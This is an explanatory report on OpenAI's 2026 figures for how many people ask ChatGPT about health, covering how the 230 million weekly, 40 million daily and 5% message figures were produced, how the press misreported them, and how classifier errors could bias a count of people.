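# OpenAI's figure of 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health

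## What OpenAI said in January 2026

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. People type or speak to it in ordinary language about nearly any subject, and a computer model writes the reply. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. This counts people, not questions, and refers to the general-purpose ChatGPT service. OpenAI calculated the figure from its own stored chats.

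Two days earlier, OpenAI had published different figures, including one of 40 million people a day. Journalists have mixed up the units, and even the countries, more than once.

### Two publications in three days

The earlier set of figures appeared on Monday 5 January in an Axios news story, *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*, based on a report that OpenAI had shared exclusively with the site. OpenAI's 18-page report, *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), opens with three figures in large type. More than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare. One in four weekly users sends at least one message about healthcare that week, and the text underneath gives the total number of users as more than 800 million "regular users". More than 40 million people turn to ChatGPT with healthcare questions every day.

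Those three figures are global, but nearly everything after them concerns the United States: insurance claims, rural areas without hospitals, doctors and nurses who use AI at work, and some results from OpenAI's own survey of US adults. The subtitle is "How Americans are navigating the system with ChatGPT". This makes it easy to misread the 40 million as a count of Americans. Axios did so, then corrected its headline and story in an editor's note. Becker's Hospital Review made the same mistake in its headline, *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*. Forty million Americans a day would be more than a tenth of the country, a far stronger claim than OpenAI made.

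OpenAI reported on the Wednesday, in a blog post titled *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), that "over 230 million people globally ask health and wellness related questions" in ChatGPT each week. OpenAI describes its method only as "de-identified analysis of conversations". De-identified means that names and other details that could identify a person have been removed. The post doesn't give the dates of the chats, a definition of a health question, or an estimate of error. A looser version of the claim, "hundreds of millions of people", appears near the top of the same page.

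The report gives little more detail. It cites "anonymized ChatGPT message data" as the source of its American statistics and gives dates for only one analysis, a count of messages sent from areas far from a hospital over four weeks in late 2025.

The two documents also differ in wording, with the report referring to questions about "healthcare" and the announcement to questions about "health and wellness". The second phrase is broader in everyday English, since it includes diets and exercise plans that involve no medical care. Kate Rouch, then OpenAI's chief marketing officer, had used ChatGPT throughout her treatment for breast cancer. She said at a company event that month that some of the questions concern a serious diagnosis like hers, and that many come from people who want to lose ten pounds at the new year. Neither document explains whether OpenAI's analysts used a broader definition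 for the second figure or only a broader phrase.

OpenAI used both figures that month rather than replacing the first with the second. At the same event, its vice-president of health, Nate Gross, repeated the report's figures: 800 million weekly users, one in four of them asking about health, and about 40 million people asking each day. The company posted a recording on 16 January as *Event Replay* (2026).

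### People, messages and conversations

Four terms distinguish these numbers. A message is one entry in a chat, and here it means an entry by the user unless otherwise stated. A conversation is one chat session of one or more messages and the replies to them. A user is, strictly, an account, because OpenAI registers accounts and can only infer the people behind them. The technical notes to Signals, a set of usage statistics that OpenAI publishes, therefore describe messages as "sent by accounts". A weekly active user is an account that uses ChatGPT at least once in a given week.

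Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT on Monday evening about a rash on her son's arm and sends two follow-up messages in the same chat. On Thursday she opens a new chat and asks how much protein there is in lentils. She has sent four messages in two conversations. A weekly count of people who ask about health would include her once, while a daily count would include her on both Monday and Thursday. Neither would include her son. These numbers would all be the same if her husband had sent the Thursday message from her account, but the weekly count would be one higher if she had sent it from a second account of her own.

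The 230 million figure counts people who send ChatGPT at least one health-related message in a seven-day period. This report calls them weekly health askers. Someone whose only health question that week is whether ice reduces pimples, an example of a non-work message in the Signals notes, counts the same as someone who spends every evening going through a relative's scan results. The figure doesn't show how much each person asked, how serious the matter was, or whether they acted on the reply.

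OpenAI's report describes "billions of messages each week" connected with healthcare, sent by a number of people in the low hundreds of millions. Some press coverage also misreported these figures. Medical Economics (2026), a magazine for physicians, changed billions of messages to billions of conversations, which would imply much more activity, since one conversation can hold dozens of messages. Business Today's *1 in 4 ChatGPT users rely on AI for healthcare support weekly* (2026) gives the correct share of users in its headline, but the line beneath puts it at 5%, which is the report's figure for messages.

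### The product and the people it did not yet have

OpenAI used the 230 million figure as evidence of demand in its 7 January announcement launching ChatGPT Health. This was a separate area inside ChatGPT with its own side menu entry, stored files and memory of past chats. Users could connect it to their medical records (in the United States only, through the records company b.well) and to apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal, so that an answer about cholesterol could draw on the person's blood tests.

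OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a small first group and offered a waitlist. People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not take part because local rules there require extra compliance work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). The 230 million had been asking their questions in ordinary ChatGPT before ChatGPT Health opened, without any medical record attached, so the figure is not a count of ChatGPT Health users.

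OpenAI planned to open the product to all users on the web and on iPhones "in the coming weeks". It began the general release on 23 July 2026, 28 weeks after its January post, and only for logged-in users in the United States aged 18 and over. The name had changed slightly, to Health in ChatGPT. According to MacRumors, the release covered the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, so nobody had to pay. OpenAI added a note about the release to the top of the January post but left the sentence about 230 million unchanged, although by then it was giving a newer figure of more than 300 million a week.

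During the months of testing, more than 70% of health-related conversations among people with access to the dedicated area took place outside it, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), even though many of these people had chosen to join a waitlist for it. This result bears directly on how to read the January number. The post does not give the number of testers. OpenAI attributes the result to health coming up in the middle of other things. For example, somebody planning the week's meals wants the recipes to allow for a food allergy, and will not move to another part of the app to say so. OpenAI therefore changed the design, and ChatGPT can now draw on connected records in any chat if the user permits it.

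At the press briefing for the July release, a member of the product team gave this figure as a share of users, "more than 70% of them", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. A share of users can differ widely from a share of conversations, because a few heavy users can account for most of the conversations. The written post, which gives a share of conversations, is the more reliable source here.

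In January 2026, OpenAI promised not to use conversations in ChatGPT Health to train its main models, and to encrypt and store them separately. Those promises applied to the new area, but the 230 million people a week asking about health were using ordinary ChatGPT, under its ordinary settings. The announcement said that ChatGPT would suggest moving a health conversation into Health for the additional protections.

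A third name that can cause confusion is ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product for hospitals and their staff. OpenAI began offering it on 8 January, one day after the consumer announcement, according to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal. Its first customers included AdventHealth and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. OpenAI had published the 230 million figure the day before, so the figure cannot include the product's users.

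### What OpenAI had at stake

A company that counts its own users for a product launch would like the count to impress, so it is reasonable to ask how OpenAI did the counting. That interest is not good evidence that the number is too high, and it doesn't indicate how far off the number might be. It could plausibly affect which of several true figures the company announces, and whether it describes the topic as "healthcare" or "health and wellness".

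OpenAI had a considerable commercial interest in health care. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) called the launch the company's biggest push yet into the field. Goldman's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026), in Fortune, described a race among technology companies to become the first place consumers take their health questions. Google had signed its own partnership with b.well the previous October. OpenAI's strongest advantage over these competitors is its very large existing audience, so it is natural that the company publicized it.

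OpenAI also had some reason not to exaggerate how many people ask ChatGPT about their health. Axios noted on 5 January that the company was facing several lawsuits from people who said that relatives had harmed or killed themselves after using the chatbot, and that some states had banned apps from offering AI therapy. OpenAI's announcement also cautioned that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

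The report also has a political purpose. Eleven pages after the three large figures, OpenAI lists what it would like governments to do. It asks them to open up publicly funded medical data and connect it securely, with privacy protections, so that AI systems can learn from it. It also asks them to reward organisations that contribute valuable de-identified datasets. It wants money and effort to go into laboratories, clinical trials and training for new kinds of health jobs. It makes two further requests about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates medical devices.

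One of these concerns AI devices for consumers. The FDA has traditionally judged a device disease by disease. OpenAI argues that applying this approach to a general-purpose AI system could mean requiring evidence for every disease a person might have, which it considers neither feasible nor necessary. It wants the agency to work out another approach with industry. The other concerns software that helps doctors make decisions. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some of these tools from device regulation, but Congress passed it before the current kind of AI existed, and OpenAI wants new guidance on where the exemption ends.

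The FDA published guidance on software for doctors on 6 January, the day between OpenAI's two publications. *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026), an opinion article in STAT, described the guidance as relaxing key device requirements, allowing many generative AI tools to reach clinics without FDA review. OpenAI's report almost certainly didn't prompt the guidance, which would have taken longer than a day to write.

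In April, OpenAI published the fuller policy document it had promised. *Keeping Patients First* (2026) opens with usage statistics from the January report, then proposes stronger rights for patients to obtain their records and move them between systems. It also proposes "regulatory sandboxes", which are supervised trials of limited length during which a state relaxes some of its rules. Stronger rights to records could benefit OpenAI, because ChatGPT Health is more useful the more records people can connect to it, and might well benefit patients too. The document calls data portability "essential for AI to be useful". According to STAT's *OpenAI wants to ‘have their cake and eat it too’*, experts who spoke to the health news site found the proposals somewhat reasonable but also disproportionately good for the company.

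## How health questions are counted without people reading the chats

OpenAI's January documents give almost no account of how the company arrived at 230 million. To check the figure, an outsider would need several things that OpenAI left out:

- What OpenAI counted as a health question, and what instructions it gave to whatever system sorted the chats.
- Which week or weeks the analysis covers, and whether 230 million people is an average week or a busy one.
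- How many messages or accounts the analysts sampled, which ones they left out, and how they scaled up the result to all users.
- How often the system labels an unrelated message as health-related, and how often it misses a real health question.
- How the analysts got from accounts to people.

OpenAI has since published a good deal about how it measures ChatGPT use, mostly through its Signals statistics. No count of people asking about health and no mention of the 230 million appear in the February overview of Signals (OpenAI, 2026), the data dictionary for the first release, or the June analysis, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026).

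The closest documented method is in *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025), for which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted a large sample of chats by topic without reading them. OpenAI's economic research team wrote the paper with David Deming, an economist at Harvard, and Signals continues the work with the same categories. Both measure the share of messages on each topic rather than the number of people, so they can show the kind of method OpenAI probably used to reach 230 million, but not the count itself.

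### Drawing the sample

The paper's analysts started with a random sample of chats by logged-in adults on consumer plans from May 2024 to mid-2025. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations, while HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* puts it at about 1.1 million. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, probably explains the difference, since it describes the sample as 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. If that is right, OpenAI confused messages with conversations in its announcement, as some journalists did with the January figures.

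Signals uses a new sample of 100,000 messages for each month. The first release covered the 18 months from July 2024 to December 2025, or 1.8 million messages. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, in a February 2026 copy, has the fullest description of how OpenAI draws the samples. OpenAI has since removed this description from the page, where Chatterji and colleagues (2026) now refer readers to a data dictionary.

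The paper's sample was drawn by picking a chat and then a message within it, while Signals samples from all messages directly. Suppose ChatGPT held only two chats, one with a single message about sunscreen and the other with 39 messages about a spreadsheet. The paper's method would have a one in two chance of picking the sunscreen message, and the Signals method would have a one in 40 chance. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the reported shares differ as a result. The health share will also differ if chats about health are longer or shorter than other chats.

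Random sampling error is small in a sample this large. If 6% of all messages were about health, the share in a random sample of 100,000 would usually be within about 0.15 percentage points of that. Errors in labelling the messages can be much larger, and a bigger sample doesn't reduce them.

Signals also excludes business accounts, people who give their age as under 18, people who have opted out of having their chats used to train OpenAI's models, deleted conversations, and banned or deactivated accounts. Some of these exclusions could affect the count of health questions more than counts for other topics. If someone asks about a sexually transmitted infection and then deletes the chat, the data omits that chat. It also omits anyone who opted out because they planned to ask such questions. OpenAI may have applied the same exclusions in January and assumed that the missing users resemble the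 rest, or it may have used a different set of accounts.

### Removing names and assigning labels

Next, an internal language model acts as a privacy filter, removing names and other identifying details from each message. The pipeline then separates the message from the account that sent it. A second model assigns the labels, and the researchers receive only the labels. For the paper, no one on the research team saw what any user had written.

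Separating messages from accounts protects users, but it also prevents this pipeline from producing a count of people like the 230 million figure. Given ten health messages with no accounts attached, nobody can tell whether ten people sent one each or one person sent all ten. OpenAI must therefore have used another process in January that kept labels linked to users. The June analysis shows that the company has such a process. OpenAI used a classifier with 53 categories to track how many different things each user in a 0.1% sample of recently created accounts had tried over time. The post does not list the categories, so it is unclear how many concern health.

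A classifier is an automated system that assigns each message or conversation to a category. For Signals, OpenAI used gpt-5-mini, one of its smaller language models. The model receives the message to be labelled, up to ten earlier messages from the same chat, and a written instruction that lists 24 topics. It must reply with only the name of one topic. OpenAI cuts each message at 5,000 characters, which is enough for most questions but could lose part of a long medical report a user pastes in.

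OpenAI includes the earlier messages because many messages make no sense alone. "What if it spreads?" could be about a rash, a rumour or a fire. Labelling whole conversations would provide more context, but some people use a single chat for everything for months, so no single topic would fit. As a compromise, OpenAI instructs the model to use the earlier messages as context but choose the topic most relevant to the last message.

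In the earlier example, a woman asked about her son's rash on Monday and the protein in lentils on Thursday. Her first message clearly belongs under health, and her two follow-ups probably do too, as long as the model is given the first message as context. The lentil question could reasonably go under health, cooking or general facts. That choice slightly affects health's share of messages, but not the weekly count of people, because the rash question already put her in the total. If the lentil question had been her only message that week, its label would determine whether she was counted.

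Before publishing Signals, OpenAI adds a little random noise to the counts behind each percentage. This technique, called differential privacy, limits what anyone could work out about a particular message from the published tables. Its main setting, ε, is 2 in the first release, which means roughly that adding or removing one message can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a tiny extra allowance. To set the amount of noise, the analysts calculated how far one message could shift the tables. A message can appear in up to 21 of them with a weight of up to 1.5, so its combined effect is at most 1.5 × √21, or about 6.87.

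The privacy guarantee covers single messages. Someone who sent fifty messages can appear in the data up to fifty times, so protecting that person equally well would take more noise. This matters little for a rounded worldwide total such as 230 million, which reveals nothing about any individual.

### What the health category takes in

One of the 24 topics is health, fitness, beauty or self-care. OpenAI's published instruction describes it as requests for help or facts about physical health, exercise, beauty and self-care. The instruction gives the model five sample messages, which are about doing one's eyebrows, starting to lose weight (in Spanish), a skincare routine for oily skin, better cardio fitness and reducing stress. None mentions an illness, a medicine or a doctor.

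The category also leaves out much that most people would call health. Under OpenAI's instruction, "Tell me about recent breakthroughs in cancer research" counts as specific information, along with examples about Marie Curie and regenerative agriculture. "Im feeling worried" counts as relationships and personal reflection. Because each message gets only one label, other health questions may be counted by task instead. A photo of a mole may count as image analysis, a leaflet from a foreign pharmacy as translation, and a letter to an insurer contesting a refused claim as writing. The instruction has no special rule for such cases.

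In the paper, this category made up 5.7% of messages. It is part of a larger group, Practical Guidance, which made up 28.3%. That group also includes tutoring and teaching, at 10.2% of messages, with how-to advice and creative ideas making up the rest.

Nobody can update the 5.7% from the Signals files. The classifier assigns all 24 topics, but the first release combines them into seven broad ones and counts health under Practical Guidance. A rise in that group could mean more health questions, or only that the school term had started. The latest release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), came out on 26 October and includes messages up to September 2026. It also uses what OpenAI calls "high-level topics", so a separate figure for health, fitness, beauty and self-care has to come from the 2025 paper.

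The paper's 5.7% is close to the January report's figure of more than 5% of messages about healthcare, but the two may not measure the same thing. The report covers insurance at length, while the published category doesn't mention it and includes questions about eyebrows, which are hardly healthcare. It seems more likely that OpenAI's analysts wrote a separate instruction for the January figures, perhaps a yes-or-no question about whether a message concerns health. That would include the messages about the mole, the leaflet and the insurer's letter. It might also include more messages that only look medical, and the number of those matters a great deal when counting people.

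Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), who work outside OpenAI, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories for *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* The histories contained 202,590 conversations. Health accounted for 5.4% of conversations in Pakistan, 6.7% in Nigeria, 7.1% in India and 11.6% in Brazil. The study counted conversations rather than messages, and its participants do paid tasks on a crowdsourcing site, so it can't confirm OpenAI's worldwide share, but the results suggest that a share of this general size is realistic.

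The Brazilian figure is more than twice the Pakistani one. Habits in the two countries may differ, but the method could also introduce errors. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella first had software group the conversations by topic, then had a language model label the individual messages in the groups that looked health-related. If the most common label in a conversation was "Not Health", they used the next most common one, so a chat that was mostly about something else could remain in the health total. This rule is sensible for a study of the health advice people receive, since a dangerous answer can come up in a chat about travel, but it makes the health share larger than a stricter rule would.

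### How often the labels are right

The usual test of a classifier is to have people label some of the same messages and compare the results. OpenAI could not do this with private chats without having someone read them, so its researchers used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with a third-party chatbot and agreed to share for research. According to a critical blog post, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, the test used 149 conversations, and the human labellers often disagreed about the topic, with an agreement score (kappa) of 0.46.

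Kappa measures how much better two labellers agree than they would by chance. It is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For example, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared their model's labels with a human reader's on 100 messages. The two agreed on 82% and would have agreed on 17% by chance, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or 0.78.

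A kappa of 0.46 is only moderate, but people also find it hard to sort messages into a long list of topics. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of people seeking advice from chatbots, had two people sort 100 messages into 25 fine-grained topics. They agreed 73% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. The language model agreed with each of them somewhat less often, about 60% of the time, with kappas of 0.55 and 0.57.

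Most such disagreements would not affect a count of health questions. If one reader labels a message tutoring and another labels it how-to advice, neither counts it as health. The count depends on how accurately health messages are separated from all others, and an overall score for 24 topics doesn't measure that separately. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's 82% doesn't either, because it measures how well their model told one type of health question from another, such as a symptom from a fitness plan, among messages already labelled as health.

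A classifier can find most of the conversations in a category and still greatly overstate the category's size by including many that don't belong. Another study of donated chats from the same four countries, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with OpenAI's paper, tested a classifier for messages that only express something and ask for nothing. The classifier found 78% of the conversations that a human reader had put in this category, but only 35% of the conversations it placed there belonged. The researchers therefore treat their figure for this category as an upper bound. Health is probably much easier to recognise than this vaguer category, and the example doesn't show that OpenAI's health labels are anywhere near as inaccurate.

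*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of Australian conversations in WildChat, also relied on OpenAI's original test. It reused the published instructions for labelling topics and did not check the results against human readers, on the grounds that earlier work had validated the instructions. It warns that labelling involves interpretation, especially when one conversation has several purposes. Studies that use the same classifier can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

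The test was also too small to show how often the classifier mislabels other conversations as health. If health made up about the same share of the 149 conversations as it does in the paper, the test contained only eight or nine health conversations and about 140 others. Even if the classifier had labelled none of those 140 as health, its true error rate on such conversations could plausibly be as high as 2%. A sample of that size can't distinguish an error rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, and that difference is very important for a count of people.

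### Why people are harder to count than messages

A false positive is a message that the classifier labels as health-related although it isn't. False positives have a limited effect on the estimated share of messages about health, partly because missed messages offset them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are about health, and the classifier finds 45 of them but also wrongly labels 1% of the other 950, or about 10 messages. Its total is 55 health messages, or 5.5%, when the true share is 5%. More than four in five of its health labels are correct, which is good enough for most purposes.

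The same classifier's mistakes affect a count of people differently from a count of messages, because a person counts as a weekly health asker if the classifier labels even one of their messages that week as being about health. The more messages someone sends, the more likely the classifier is to mislabel at least one, so a person who asked nothing about health can be counted even if the classifier labels all their other messages correctly.

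The size of the problem depends on how many messages people send. By mid-2025 about 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT and sending about 18 billion messages, as Thoughtful Technologist notes from the paper. That is an average of 25.7 messages each, or about 26. Let f be the false-positive rate, the chance that the classifier wrongly labels any one non-health message. The chance that it gets one such message right is 1 − f, and the chance that it gets n of them right in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, assuming that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error, and so of a wrong count, is

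1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If n is 25.7, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly count about 2.5% of the people who asked nothing about health that week. A rate of 0.5% would wrongly count 12% of them, and a rate of 1% would wrongly count 23%.

The table shows how this could affect the published figure. The last column estimates the true number of people who ask about health each week by working backwards from 230 million. It assumes 800 million weekly users, the round number in OpenAI's January report, and a classifier that misses no one who asked about health.

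| False-positive rate per message | Non-askers wrongly counted if everyone sends 25.7 messages | Non-askers wrongly counted if use is uneven | True number of askers behind a count of 230 million, with equal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 215 million |
| 0.5% | 12% | 10% | 152 million |
| 1% | 23% | 17% | 62 million |

These are illustrations, not estimates of OpenAI's error. The bottom row in particular is probably too pessimistic, for several reasons.

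People do not all send the same number of messages. The third column shows a hypothetical case in which four in five non-askers send 5 messages a week and the rest send 108, which keeps the average about the same. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a heavy user then has a 66% chance of being wrongly counted as asking about health, against about 5% for a light user. But each person is counted only once, however many of their messages the classifier gets wrong. Fewer people are therefore counted by mistake than if everyone sent the same number of messages, and this effect grows as use becomes more uneven.

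Non-askers also probably send fewer messages than the average user. Heavy users are likely to ask at least one health question in a week, and the non-askers will include many people who opened the app only once or twice. If non-askers sent 10 messages each, a false-positive rate of 0.5% would wrongly count about 5% of them instead of 12%.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. A nurse who spends an afternoon rewriting a hospital's parking rules might send thirty messages full of medical words. Each message also serves as context for the next, so the classifier may repeat a misreading. If it wrongly labels all thirty as health questions, it has made thirty errors but added only one person to the count. For a given rate of false positives, clustered errors affect fewer people than errors scattered at random.

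Missed messages, by contrast, lower the count. If the classifier misses one health message in five, it would miss 20% of the people who sent a single health message that week but fewer than 1% of those who sent three, again assuming the errors are independent. The people missed would mostly be those who asked one passing question, who are also the hardest to classify with confidence. If there are many of them, they could offset many of the false positives or even outnumber them, so the published figure could be too low as well as too high.

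People outside OpenAI don't know its error rate for health questions or how many messages are sent by people who ask nothing about health. OpenAI's analysts may have measured both and corrected for them. To do so, they would take the observed share of askers, subtract the share of non-askers they expect to be wrongly counted, and divide the result by one minus that expected share. They may also have set the classifier to label a message as health only when the case was clear, which would reduce false positives but miss more health questions.

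A larger test would resolve much of this uncertainty without anyone reading a private chat. If it used 5,000 public messages that human readers had judged unrelated to health, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 5 wrong labels, and a rate of 1% would produce about 50. If OpenAI published the result and the instruction it used for the January count, outsiders could judge how close 230 million is likely to be to the true number.

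## How 230 million, 40 million and 5% fit together

OpenAI's published figures are mostly consistent with one another, but outsiders can't rerun its classifier, and the same classifier errors could affect all the figures. The January 2026 figures fit a believable pattern, in which most people who ask about health do so on only one day a week and send a handful of messages. Only the phrase "billions of messages each week" is hard to reconcile with the rest.

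### One in four of how many?

One in four of the January report's 800 million users is 200 million people. TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day* printed that result, but OpenAI didn't. OpenAI then announced 230 million, which is 28.75% of 800 million. Most people would round that to 29% or "nearly three in ten".

Rounding alone can't explain the difference. "One in four" could reasonably mean up to about 27%, but 27% of 800 million is only 216 million.

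A larger user base explains most of the difference. The January report's total of 800 million weekly users was already three months old. OpenAI (2025) had given "800M+" weekly users and 4 million developers on the page for its October developer conference, and the January report closes with the same two numbers. On 27 February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. If ChatGPT grew steadily between October and February, it had about 865 million weekly users when OpenAI announced the 230 million figure. That makes the share 26.6%, close to one in four.

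It might have been even closer, because OpenAI said in April that it had reached 900 million weekly users in December 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time*. That would make the share 25.6%. But TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) dates that milestone to February, so 900 million is best treated as an upper estimate for early January.

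The other possible explanation is the broader phrase "health and wellness". Outsiders can't check this without OpenAI's definitions, but the sums suggest that the wording made little difference. A quarter of 865 million is 216 million, so only 14 million of the 230 million would have asked about wellness but not healthcare in a given week. If "one in four" was rounded up from 22.5%, that number would be 35 million. Either seems low for everyone who asks about diets, sleep or exercise and nothing medical. OpenAI probably used one definition, or two very similar ones, and described it differently in the two documents.

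### Forty million a day

Forty million people a day adds up to 280 million over a week, counting each person once for every day they ask. That averages 1.4 days per person if 200 million people ask in a week, or 1.2 days if 230 million do.

An average this low also means that at least 60% of weekly health askers asked on only one day. Each of the 200 million people in the weekly count asked on at least one day, which leaves 80 million of the 280 million person-days as repeat days. If everyone who came back did so only once, 80 million people asked on two days and the other 120 million on one. If fewer people came back more often, more than 120 million asked on only one day.

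The first page of OpenAI's report describes the 40 million as weekly users who "prompt about healthcare every day". They can't all be the same people each day, because the weekly figure is much larger than 40 million. Someone who asks on all seven days adds six repeat days, so 80 million repeat days allow for at most 13 million such people. The rest of the 40 million changes from day to day.

These limits depend on rounded numbers. If "more than 40 million" means 45 million, the average is about 1.6 days and at least 42% asked only once. Most people would still be occasional users.

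The 40 million people who ask about health on a given day are also 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users. eMarketer's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly* gives this percentage correctly, and a paragraph later says that 5% of messages are about health. The two percentages match by coincidence. If people sent twice as many messages about each health problem, the share of messages about health would rise, but the share of users asking about it would not change.

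### Five per cent of how many messages?

OpenAI's January documents give no total for all ChatGPT messages. Chatterji and colleagues give the nearest available total, 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025. That is about 2.6 billion a day, in line with the "over 2.5 billion" in United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

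Five per cent of 18 billion messages a week is 900 million health messages. Divided among 200 million people, that is 4.5 messages each. If each person asks on 1.4 days a week, they send about 3.2 messages on each of those days. The woman who asked about her son's rash and then sent two follow-ups would be typical.

These numbers are plausible, but 0.9 billion falls short of "billions". Part of the shortfall comes from using a total for July, since ChatGPT gained users in the second half of the year. If 865 million people each sent the same 25.7 messages a week as in July, the total would be 22.2 billion, including 1.1 billion health messages. To reach 2 billion health messages at a share of 5%, ChatGPT would need 40 billion messages a week, more than twice the July volume.

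Faster growth could in principle have produced that. Daily messages rose nearly sixfold, from about 451 million in June 2024 to more than 2.6 billion in June 2025. Another six months at that pace would have brought the weekly total to about 43 billion, 5% of which is just over 2 billion. But the number of users rose by only about a quarter in those six months, so each user would have had to send nearly twice as many messages as before. OpenAI's June 2026 analysis found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. Even if every ChatGPT user had increased their use by half, which the analysis doesn't show, the health total would be about 1.7 billion messages a week.

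Counting ChatGPT's replies as messages would close the gap more easily. Each user message normally gets one reply, so 1.1 billion would become 2.2 billion. The 5% share would stay about the same, because the total would double too. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) hints at this. It puts health traffic at "billions of messages a week" in a passage about how often ChatGPT's responses contain possible factual errors, and a count made for that purpose could easily include the responses.

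A wider definition of health is a weaker explanation. It would have to cover about 9% of all messages to reach 2 billion, but OpenAI put the share at "more than 5%" in the same sentence as "billions". Including business accounts wouldn't explain much either. OpenAI had more than 9 million paying business users by February, and if each sent 100 messages a week, 5% of those messages would add only 45 million.

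Somebody at OpenAI may also have written "billions" for a number such as 1.2 billion. Loose wording and counting replies both seem more likely than a sudden doubling in how much people write. The Signals data doesn't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI publishes shares of messages and rankings of countries there but not the total volume.

### A rough check from the American figures

Two tables in OpenAI's January report can be used to make another estimate, but they need some correction first. They cover "hospital deserts", which OpenAI defines as places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general medical or children's hospital. One table gives the number of healthcare messages from such places in each state "in a sample month", and the other gives a percentage for each state.

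The numbers in the monthly table add up to about 555,000, but in the text OpenAI gives an average of more than 580,000 a week, which would be over 2.3 million in four weeks. The most likely explanation is that the table shows a weekly average from the sample month.

OpenAI describes Wyoming's 4.15% as its share of all messages from hospital deserts, but Wyoming sent 3,308 of those 555,000 messages, or 0.6%. The percentages for all the states also add up to only 46%. They make much more sense as the share of each state's own healthcare messages that came from a hospital desert.

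If both corrections are right, Oregon's 54,660 messages were 3.4% of the state's healthcare messages, so people there sent about 1.6 million a week. The same calculation for the 48 states with usable figures gives a total of about 125 million a week. California comes first with 20 million, followed by Texas and New York with nearly 13 million each, roughly in line with their populations.

If Americans send 125 million health messages a week, that is 11% of a worldwide total of 1.1 billion, but only 6% of 2 billion. OpenAI doesn't publish the American share of ChatGPT messages, so we can't be sure which total is right. But 6% looks low for the company's home market, which is some evidence that users themselves send closer to one billion health messages a week than two. If the table covered a whole month, Americans would send only about 30 million a week, or 3% of the smaller total, which is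 hard to believe.

### Why the messages reach only a quarter of users

If 5% of messages are about health and the average user sends 25.7 messages a week, it may seem odd that three in four users send no health message at all. Suppose that everyone sent the average number and that each message had the same 5% chance of being about health, whoever sent it. By the formula used earlier for false positives, the share of users with at least one health message would then be

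1 − 0.95²⁵·⁷ ≈ 73%

That would be about 585 million of 800 million users. OpenAI's figure is 25% of users, so health messages must come from far fewer people than if they were spread evenly.

Two ordinary features of chatbot use could produce these figures even if ChatGPT has no distinct group of health users, such as people with chronic illnesses, who send most of the health messages. Such a group may still exist.

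People use ChatGPT very unevenly. In the earlier example, four in five people send 5 messages a week and the rest send 108. If each message still has a 5% chance of being about health, nearly all the heavy users send at least one health message, but only 23% of the light users do. Overall, 38% of users ask about health, about half the share if everyone sent the same number of messages.

Messages also come in groups, because people ask follow-up questions. Suppose people send messages in blocks of three on one subject, and each block has a 5% chance of being about health. If everyone sent the same number of messages, 36% of users would ask about health in a week. If some users also sent more messages than others, the share would fall to 23%, slightly below OpenAI's one in four.

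In that last case, everybody has the same interest in health, and users differ only in how much they write. The fifth who write the most would still make up nearly three-quarters of the weekly health askers. The real distribution of messages is unknown, so the close match with OpenAI's figure is partly luck. But the example shows that a weekly share of 25% doesn't mean only a quarter of ChatGPT's users consult it about health. Many of those who don't ask about health this week will do so next week or the week after, so the monthly share is probably well above a quarter.

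### From 230 million to 300 million

OpenAI repeated the January figure on 18 June, writing that "more than 230 million people" turned to ChatGPT each week for help with health and wellness. On 23 July, it put the number at more than 300 million.

If the 230 million in the June post and the later 300 million were both up to date, the number of people asking ChatGPT about health each week rose by 70 million in 35 days. That is very unlikely, because ChatGPT's total weekly users grew by only about 100 million between late February and late July. The June post almost certainly reused the January count. OpenAI compared the 300 million with January when it briefed reporters, according to Fierce Healthcare, so the increase is 30% over 28 weeks.

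ChatGPT was growing overall during this period. On 28 July, The Information (2026) reported from figures shared inside OpenAI that the chatbot was about to reach 1 billion weekly users, a target the company had hoped to meet by the end of 2025. If the total was about 1 billion, 300 million is about 30% of it.

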